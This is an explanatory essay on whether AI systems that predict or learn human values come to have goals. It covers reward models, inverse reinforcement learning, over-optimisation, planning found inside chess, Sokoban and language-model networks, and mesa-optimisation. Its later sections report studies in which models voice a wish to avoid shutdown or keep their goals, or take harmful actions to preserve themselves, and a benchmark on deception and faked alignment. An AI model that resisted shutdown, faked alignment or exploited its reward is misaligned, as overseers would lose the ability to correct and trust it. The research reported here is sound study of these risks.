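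Individual tastes are harder to learn. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) paired answers that met a particular user's stated wishes with answers that ignored them. The best system reached 75.94% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance. But in the main test the systems were told nothing about the user, so they could only guess what a typical person would want. The score may also be slightly inflated, because the top system had written the answers itself and human raters found the answers that ignored the user's wishes somewhat less helpful in general.

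### Predicting moral judgements

Researchers have run similar tests on moral questions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an early system called Delphi, which learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly by educated crowd workers in the United States. More recent studies mostly question general language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human answers from the Moral Machine, a large online study of dilemmas for self-driving cars. The models had between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. The distance D between a model's preferences and people's shrank with the model's size S roughly as

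$$D \propto S^{-0.10},$$

so making a model ten times as large reduced the distance by about 21%. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models.

A model can agree with most people and still be wrong about how divided they are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) therefore compares the share of people who find an action acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that do. If 60 people in 100 accept the action and the model accepts it every time, the model matches the majority but its share is 0.4 too high. Models often make this kind of error. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 and GPT models agreed well with people overall but were overconfident where people disagreed. A measure of how often preferences fall near an even split was 0.6 for people and at most 0.2 for these models, although two other models came close to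 the human figure. Some tests hide the problem. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) points out that an earlier study, which found language models better than people at recognising moral values, decided the right answers by strict majority vote and so kept only the clearer cases.

Small changes in wording can also expose gaps. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models matched human ratings on 30 familiar scenarios, then changed a few words in each. People think campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners is much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two as equally moral. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were small or old even then, so this result is probably weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

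A more persistent problem is that models give the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The verdicts often matched, but the models gave different weight than people did to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of 125 and 742 people about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the character of the two versions of the doctor in the same order as people did, but they described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

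None of these failures seems to come from a lack of goals. A model that misjudges how divided people are needs better data or a better loss function. A predictor could learn that 60% of people accept an action just as it learns that 60% of sentences continue with "stove". For contested moral claims, Bengio and colleagues' Predictor would presumably record who made them, as it does with other disputed claims. The successes don't clearly show that goal-free learning works, because the chat models in these studies had usually also been trained with reinforcement learning. Delphi is a better example of learning moral judgements from fixed data.

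Models' decisions can also differ from their stated moral positions, as earlier studies cited in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' choices in a game. In it, 175 people spent 144 turns choosing which of six potions to learn to brew, with no extra pay for learning any of them. People gradually explored, and they differed considerably from one another. Most of the five models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or performed poorly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. The models were making their own choices rather than predicting people's, so their choices may not show all they had learned about human curiosity.

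### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer people's values from their behaviour rather than their judgements, by finding the reward that would explain what they do. If a woman walks to the kitchen every morning and makes coffee, the program infers that she values coffee. This is a kind of prediction, and the program can make it without wanting anything.

To learn human values, a system does need to assume something about how well people pursue them. Suppose Tom eats a biscuit every afternoon. Three different explanations predict this same behaviour. He may like biscuits and be good at getting what he likes, he may want to lose weight but have a weak will, or he may even hate biscuits and always do the opposite of what he wants.

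Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all the person's skill and bias in turning values into behaviour. An explanation fits the observed policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function, such as one that produces π regardless of the reward. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner can predict everything the person will do.

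Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough. If a reasonable pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), which describes someone who values the opposite and is bad at getting it in exactly the way that produces the same behavior. The second pair is only two minus signs longer than the first. Other absurd explanations, such as that the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, are probably simpler than the true one, which has to include all of people's biases. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

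The same ambiguity exists in reward models. If we change the scores 2 and 1 to −2 and −1, and assume people tend to choose the answer with the *lower* score, the formula still predicts 73%. Developers rule out the reversed scores by assuming people usually choose what is better and that their mistakes are random. If raters regularly fall for flattery, the reward model will score flattery as something they value.

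Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and that no observation can supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Human writing is full of such judgements, including remarks like "he wanted to stop but couldn't", so a language model has much more information than a program that only observes Tom eating. Treating those remarks as evidence about Tom's values is still an assumption, though a reasonable one. The theorem applies to both predictors and agents, so making the learner pursue goals would not remove the need for such assumptions.

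### Acting while unsure of the goal

Some researchers want the value learner to be an agent from the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that if a robot adopted the reward of a person who wants coffee, it would want coffee for itself. The paper instead proposes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has a fixed goal from the beginning, which is to maximize the human's reward, although it is uncertain what that goal involves.

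In their example, the human needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to do whatever is best at the moment would conclude from the two staples that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

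So the human has a reason to teach. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves this out because it assumes she acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that merely earned the most reward. It did best when it expected the human to be moderately rational. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and it could not tell many possible rewards apart if it expected perfection.

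*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, which also works without assuming that the human is rational. The robot still needs some account of how the human's choices relate to her values, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the robot can't learn this from her behaviour alone.

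### Acting on predicted approval

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed something between a reward model and a robot of this kind. He imagines an overseer, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In most cases Hugh doesn't have to rate the action, because Arthur only needs to predict his rating.

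Arthur acts, so it isn't a tool, but consequences affect its choices only through how it predicts Hugh would judge them. If Hugh would disapprove of Arthur copying itself to another computer, Arthur won't do it, however useful the copy might be for the task. Arthur also has no reason to trick the real Hugh into giving better ratings, because it picks the action it predicts Hugh would approve of rather than trying to cause approval.

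Christiano thinks this design would fail less severely than one with a fixed goal. If Hugh were tired and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against its users and hide that it was doing so. However, Arthur can't use a plan if Hugh wouldn't see its merits. In chess, for example, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. To address this, Christiano proposes giving the imagined Hugh more time, computers and assistants, including earlier versions of Arthur.

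The ratings also need to reflect how much worse each action is than the best one. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives waiting 0.995 whenever the bridge is sound, because a short delay hardly matters, waiting has a higher expected rating than crossing, so Arthur waits.

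Christiano's own main doubt is that, to predict Hugh well, Arthur might run internal calculations *because* they help it predict, which is already a small goal. He suggests that Arthur could also choose its calculations by approval, but he expects the success of this approach to depend on how AI develops. If developers searched for any network that earned high approval in tests, he says, they would have little control over what it was internally trying to do. Modern training is closer to such a search than to writing Arthur's rule into a program.

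### Knowing and caring

Large language models made this an argument about real systems. Older thought experiments illustrated the danger of a machine that follows instructions too literally. A broom told to fill a cauldron flooded the room, and a genie asked to get a man's mother out of a burning building threw her out of it. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had weakened this worry, because it usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions.

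Barnett distinguished between a system that understands human values internally, one that provides an explicit function people can use to judge reliably how good or bad an outcome is, and one that cares about good outcomes. He agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had always expected advanced AI to understand people. But he quoted their writings from 2016 and 2017 to argue that they had also expected the explicit function to be hard to get. He thought GPT-4 was close to providing one as good as an average person's judgement, though he did not claim that it cared about good outcomes.

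Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. They said they had never expected a very capable AI to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. They thought the difficulty was getting human values into the AI's own preferences, and the complexity of those values mattered because few possible sets of preferences would match them. One reply compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger to ask the same question. Either would give you a usable judge of outcomes without making a powerful AI prefer what the judge recommends.

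Soares wrote that the hard part was finding a description of what people value that would still be right after a powerful system had pursued it as far as it could. Knowing that you should call an ambulance when your car has a flat tyre and your passenger is in labour was, he wrote, never the difficulty. He didn't think ordinary people could directly supply such a description of values, so matching their answers was not enough.

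Barnett seems to be right that a system that can judge outcomes well enough to be useful is a real advance, and the passages he quotes do suggest that the lack of one was once part of the worry. His critics are right that this ability doesn't provide motivation. Both sides agree that a system can know a great deal about human values without caring about them, which is the point that matters most for tools. Yudkowsky considers this dangerous because he expects the system to care about something else. If it cares about nothing, its indifference to human values is harmless, and people can consult its knowledge as they would a map.

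A few participants doubted that the distinction between predicting human preferences and holding them was so clear in language models. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicted them, since nobody had examined its internals and either found its motives or shown that it had none. A chatbot trained to be helpful estimates what would help and also produces the helpful answer, because training has changed it to do so.

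### When something searches for high scores

Soares's objection applies even if the value learner has no goals, because people rarely want a system that evaluates outcomes just to read its evaluations. They use it to choose among plans or to train another system, and both uses involve searching for whatever gets the highest score.

Suppose a reward model is right about every answer except one in a thousand, a smooth falsehood to which it gives a higher score than anything else. In a test on random pairs, about 0.2% of pairs would contain such an answer, so the model would look nearly perfect. Now let a program generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. With n answers, the chance that it keeps a falsehood is

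$$1 - 0.999^{n}.$$

This is 1.6% for 16 answers, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. The reward model is the same in each case, and only the search becomes more thorough.

Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in a 2023 paper. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preference labels. As they optimised a language model harder against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

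Later studies found that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well a language model trained with it will perform. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the standard benchmark tended to produce worse language models. Malik and colleagues' newer benchmark predicts results better, especially when a program picks the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, they found that the reward model also needs to come from the same family as the language model it trains, or performance can drop sharply.

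*R-Align* (2026) links the problem to reasons by studying reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. On one benchmark, the reward models' accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the language models trained on them (r = 0.366). The correlation was 0.947 for a score that also took into account whether the reasoning was sound. This makes Machidon and Centa Strahovnik's findings more worrying. A system that reaches the usual verdict for an unusual reason does no harm on ordinary questions, but an optimiser will search for cases where the usual and unusual reasons lead to different verdicts.

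In all these studies, the pressure comes from the optimiser, which exploits the value learner, itself only a function. Generating fewer candidates or having a person check the highest-scoring one can reduce this pressure. Making the value learner an agent would not fix its errors. A robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game would have a reason to ask before acting on a strange conclusion, but this is an advantage only if the robot has not already ruled out the truth. If it were as confident in the smooth falsehood as the reward model is, it would have no reason to ask.

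### Learning by asking

There is a good case that a system must ask questions to learn values well. Ma and colleagues' systems could not tell what a particular user wanted because they knew nothing about the user, and asking one question might have been enough to find out. Old text also contains little about situations that nobody has met before, which are the ones Soares worries about. A learner that chooses its questions can also need far fewer, as in the bracket tests.

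Asking questions doesn't by itself make the learner an agent, just as choosing loads didn't make the bracket program one. To learn how the human in the earlier example values paperclips, a program could ask whether she would rather have 50 paperclips or 50 staples, and then use the same halving rule to narrow the range for θ after each reply. The robot in the cooperative game, by contrast, asks because the answer will help it get more reward for her, and it would stay silent or guess if that worked better.

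However, a learner's questions can change people's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions affects how people report their own values. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a neutral question and 90% say yes to a leading one. The best possible forecast of a single answer has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the neutral question and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the leading one. If developers reward the learner for predicting the replies to its own questions, it will learn to ask leading ones. It would then be steering people, like the forecaster that improves its accuracy by causing a bank run.

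Developers can avoid this reward by using a written rule to choose questions, recording the wording with every answer, and testing the system on questions that somebody else wrote. The system would learn that 60% of people say yes to one wording and 90% to the other. Those numbers would not show which answer reflects what people really value, so the developers would have to decide that.

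## Do planning and goals appear in networks not built to have them?

Bengio and colleagues hope that a network will not acquire goals if its training does not reward it for its effects on the world, but their critics worry that it might anyway. Researchers can now investigate part of this dispute by looking inside networks built without a planner.

"Having a goal" can mean at least three things. A network may plan, which means it works out something it will produce later and uses this to choose what it produces now, as when it picks "rabbit" to end a line of verse before writing the line. A language model may voice a character who has goals, as it does when it continues a swindler's letter. Or a system may have a stable goal that guides its outputs across many unrelated tasks and prompts. Only a stable goal would give a system a lasting reason to stay switched on or gather resources.

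Between its input and its output, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from the activations, such as the move a chess player will make next turn. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations partway through a computation and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were using the supposed plan.

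### Looking ahead in chess

Strong chess programs usually search through sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. Leela Chess Zero combines such a search with a neural network that takes in one position and outputs a probability for each legal move. Nothing in the network's design makes it consider later moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and tested whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself.

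The researchers started with 900,000 online chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of these puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so they could alter the activations for one square at a time. They changed the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. Then they copied one square's activations from the changed position into the computation for the original.

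Interfering with the square of the player's second move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in one layer, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most important other square, excluding the first move's square and the square the researchers had altered. If the network only judged the present position, a square like h4 should not matter much, since the rook gets there a turn later. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

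Jenner and colleagues chose positions that call for look-ahead, and they didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network considers alternative sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

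The network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output was another move. Tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones. But later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When they shifted the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

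The training targets don't seem to be the cause, because the search that generates them would have put 93.1% of its weight on the right moves. The network had apparently learned a habit that works in most games but overrides its look-ahead in unusual ones. Finding a planner inside a network therefore doesn't show that the planner controls what the network does. This is mildly reassuring about networks that contain planners, but it also means a network may have abilities its outputs don't reveal.

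Leela's network had no planner, but the version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by supervised training on the results of searches by an earlier Leela. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took this approach further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

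This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles began from positions in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. It was weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2299 compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. The results show that supervised training on fixed examples can pass on much of a planner's skill, which supports the hope of building capable systems without reinforcement learning. But this training needed an existing planner to label the examples, and medicine has no equivalent of Stockfish that could label 15 billion experiments. The results also don't show whether the network looks ahead internally or recognises an enormous number of patterns.

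### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner may make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone. Its layers run several times before each move, which gives it time to improve an answer, but it had no built-in model of what its moves would do and no search program.

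The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes a longer path that worked replaced one that led nowhere. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five turns, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network were using the time to improve a plan.

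To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, half with routes for the player and half with routes for a box. The player normally took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route and the pattern for a direction to those at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the player solved the level by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts when they altered its own path, and in 56.2% to 80.6% when they altered a box's path. Random changes of similar size led to the long route in at most about a third of attempts. The network also began to benefit from extra thinking time around the point in training when the plans became readable.

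Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Certain groups of activations each stand for one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move that way. The learned parameters extend each path by a square or so at a time. A wall produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase it, and where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored values of the 59 groups that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 groups cut it by 10.5%. Using their understanding of the mechanism, the researchers multiplied the path-extending parameters by 1.4, which let the network solve a level of 40 by 40 squares although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

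This is probably the clearest evidence that rewarding results can produce real planning that nobody programmed. It also shows that a label such as "model-free" describes the design and training but not the finished network. The evidence is still narrow. The network's activations have the same grid layout as the board, which makes plans easy to store, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any sort of environment.

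### Learned optimisation

In 2019, before any of these experiments, Evan Hubinger and colleagues named the possibility that worries Bengio's critics. Their paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes training as an optimiser because it searches for parameters that score well. The network it finds might sometimes be an optimiser too, with an objective represented inside it, and they called such a network a mesa-optimiser. They expected mesa-optimisers to be more likely on varied tasks, where a short search procedure can cover more cases than a long list of rules.

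If this happens, the internal objective could differ from the one the developers trained for, and the difference might not show until circumstances changed. Worse, a network that detected it was in training might behave well only to keep its objective from being altered. Both dangers were hypothetical, because Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of a mesa-optimiser.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their Sokoban-playing network settles whether mesa-optimisers that act can exist. They also found a small mismatch between its objective and its reward. The network lost 0.1 points for every step in training, but the activations that hold its plans don't record path length. It usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path joins up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

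They seem to be right about the search. It is less clear whether the network has an objective in Hubinger's sense, because its preferences are spread through the rules that extend, erase and compare paths. If it has a goal, it is to connect the boxes to the targets on the current board. Nothing in the study suggests that it represents its own training or anything else outside the game, so it has no way to hide its objective or protect itself. The network is an example of learned optimisation, but not of the deceptive kind. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

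### Planning a rhyme

Planning is harder to explain in a language model that has only been pretrained, because no reward depends on what its words lead to. But people who write verse often choose the early words of a line to suit the rhyme at its end. A model that works out the likely rhyme in advance will predict those early words better, so pretraining could favour planning.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it produced the rhyme, they broke its activations down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit",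 the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", so the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some. The model had also been trained further to act as an assistant, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough to produce planning.

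*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to output that word (forward planning) and to output earlier words that fit it (backward planning). In the simplest test, models continued the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" has to come before "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters reliably output "an". The smallest always output the more common "a".

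In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Removing such features made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making them five times as strong made "an" more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model can produce "a" by default, without a plan.

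Rhymes gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for a rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, the larger models used a different rhyme about 40% of the time. The models planned forwards, but they showed little sign of planning backwards, because the words they produced on the way to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words had.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had each model write the second line of a couplet, then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word that rhymed with the removed line more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading up to the rhyme. When they changed the activations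 at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, the rest of the second line generally changed to suit it.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different methods. Hanna and Ameisen picked out rhyme features with a rule that they say misses many of them, whereas Maar and colleagues used the average difference between lines with different rhymes, which needs no such rule. Maar and colleagues' study also bears on whether goals require reward. Nearly half of its models had gone through pretraining only, and these planned too, though less strongly than the versions with further training, so some planning towards an output doesn't depend on reward for results.

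Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give a reason for caution here. In the largest models from three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when they replaced those activations, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of samples at the best layer. The others still used the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme, until the end of the second line. Looking up a rhyme when it is needed takes less foresight than choosing a word in advance. In ordinary prose, the probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from overall word frequencies.

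The plans that researchers have found in these models cover a phrase or a line and appear where the text calls for them. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason the plans are so short. During pretraining, the model always receives the correct text so far, even where its own choice would have been wrong, so its planning mistakes never affect the text it has to continue. They expect that models trained by reinforcement on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan.

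### Predicting people who have goals

Predicting human writing takes much more than planning rhymes. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that a model can also infer what a text's author probably believes and wants, and that these inferences shape the text it produces. He was answering the objection that models are trained only on text, without access to the intentions behind it.

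Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of letters from honest and dishonest people selling used cars, each printed after a garage's report on the car. One report mentions a broken gearbox, but the seller writes that the car has never had a problem. If dishonest sellers write this 80% of the time and honest ones 5%, the probability that this seller is dishonest is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. The letter then gives the mileage, which dishonest sellers understate 70% of the time and honest sellers 1%. A model that infers the type of seller from the earlier claim assigns a probability of about 66% to an understated figure, while a model that uses only the average rate for all sellers assigns about 36%. The average loss is 0.64 for the first model and 0.83 for the second, so pretraining favours the model that keeps track of the seller's aims.

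A network can represent the seller's aims without having them. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus compared a pretrained model to the laws of physics, which don't want anything even though they govern people who do. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, and it argues that the older categories of agent, oracle and tool fit the model badly. The analogy describes well what pretraining rewards, but it isn't evidence about any particular network. A simulator could in principle contain a planner with aims of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues feared.

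Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar argument in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits all the same answers. A person playing honestly has one object in mind, but the model can continue the game in many ways, with different objects. The same may be true of a character's goals. Until the text establishes what a character wants, a model can continue it in several ways, and changing a few words of the prompt can produce a character who wants the opposite.

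Playing a character can still have real effects. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that developers had trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. Given the written record of a chess game, it earned a rating of 1755 against other programs. It had learned from the games of players who were trying to win, so a likely continuation is often a good move. Its opponents can lose even if the model is only continuing a record. Shanahan and colleagues warned that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do as much harm as one that really had the instinct, if it could send emails or use other tools.

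The danger from a character's goal ends when a developer changes the prompt, much as Christiano thought users could withdraw the goals they supplied. But it can last as long as a scaffold keeps repeating the same description. Hubinger worries about a goal stored in the parameters, which would survive a change of prompt.

### Answers about being switched off

One way to look for stable goals in a language model is to ask it what it wants. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using language models to write thousands of test questions. Some were about whether an AI would want more resources, or would accept being shut down or having its goals changed. They tested models of several sizes, before and after training on human preferences. Larger models more often expressed a desire to gain resources and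 keep their current goals, and training on preferences strengthened the stated desire to avoid being shut down.

Models that had only gone through pretraining may have given these answers by imitating human writing. This is a simpler explanation than the one many readers gave at the time, that the answers were early signs of instrumental goals. The tests asked for an AI assistant's reply, and human writing contains many stories in which an AI refuses to be switched off. A better predictor would reproduce such stories more faithfully, which could explain why larger models gave these answers more often. Such an answer shows that a model can voice a character that wants to survive, but not that the model would act to survive while voicing any other character.

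If this explanation is right, changing what people write about AI should change the answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by varying the amount and kind of writing about AI in pretraining data. Adding text in which AI systems behave well improved pretrained models' scores on alignment tests, and some of the benefit remained after the training that turned them into assistants. The result supports the view that pretrained models learn what sort of character an AI is from their training text. It also suggests that treating such characters as harmless fiction is risky, because the character was still there when later training began.

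Evidence from finished assistants is also hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation, one of which put 16 major models in acute crises where they faced shutdown. The models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenarios made a harmful action the only way to protect their goal, and some models justified that action by their value to the organisation instead of by any interest in their own survival. The review judges self-preservation only a weakly plausible explanation, because the scenarios could have triggered simpler patterns that produce the same behaviour. Neither study tested quieter forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources long before any threat.

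A more informative experiment would keep the threat of shutdown the same and vary the character and type of text. Researchers could have one pretrained model continue the story of a loyal robot that is happy to be switched off, the log of a payroll program and the diary of a machine that fears death. If the model only voices characters, resistance should appear mainly in the diary. If the model has a stable goal of staying in operation, some resistance should appear in all three, perhaps in less obvious forms, such as a payroll program that keeps finding reasons to delay its replacement.

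## Does training on outcomes make language models goal-directed?

A language model can learn from human writing to voice characters who want to survive, so a finished model that talks about survival may have learned to do so before it was trained on outcomes. To find out what outcome training adds, researchers need to keep the test the same and change only the training. Comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate the effect of outcome training, because they also differ in size, data and much else.

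### One model at sixteen stages

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He and colleagues tested whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson gave these tasks to 16 published copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, each saved at a different stage of its training. The earliest copy had gone through pretraining and supervised training. The next had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training in the table), and the other 14 came from outcome training.

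GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same replies as a check.

| Stage | Tasks with a positive reply | How often the two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Preference training | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Outcome training, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Outcome training, step 600 | 31.6% | 69.7% |
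| Outcome training, step 1,050 | 18.4% | 80.3% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Most of the rise came before outcome training began. Preference training raised the number of positive tasks from 19 to 29, and the first 200 steps of outcome training added only six more. Those six may be partly luck, since the share of positive tasks was 34.2% at the stage tested just before this peak and 38.2% at the one just after. At the peak, the two judges agreed only slightly more often than they would have if one had guessed at random.

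The fall has better support. Between the earliest copy and the final one, 13 tasks went from positive to negative and three went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% after supervised training to 22.4% at the end. The fall may be due to a length limit, though. The researchers cut off replies at 1,024 tokens, and outcome training often makes a model's reasoning longer, so some later copies may have run out of space before proposing anything.

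The copy with the most outcome training had the lowest rate, which is hard to explain if rewarding results steadily builds up instrumental goals. But anyone who thinks this training leaves such behaviour alone has to explain why the rate fell by more than two thirds during it, even though correct mathematics and working code have so little to do with shutdown or deception. A researcher who tested only two of the copies could have reported a rise or a fall, depending on which two she picked.

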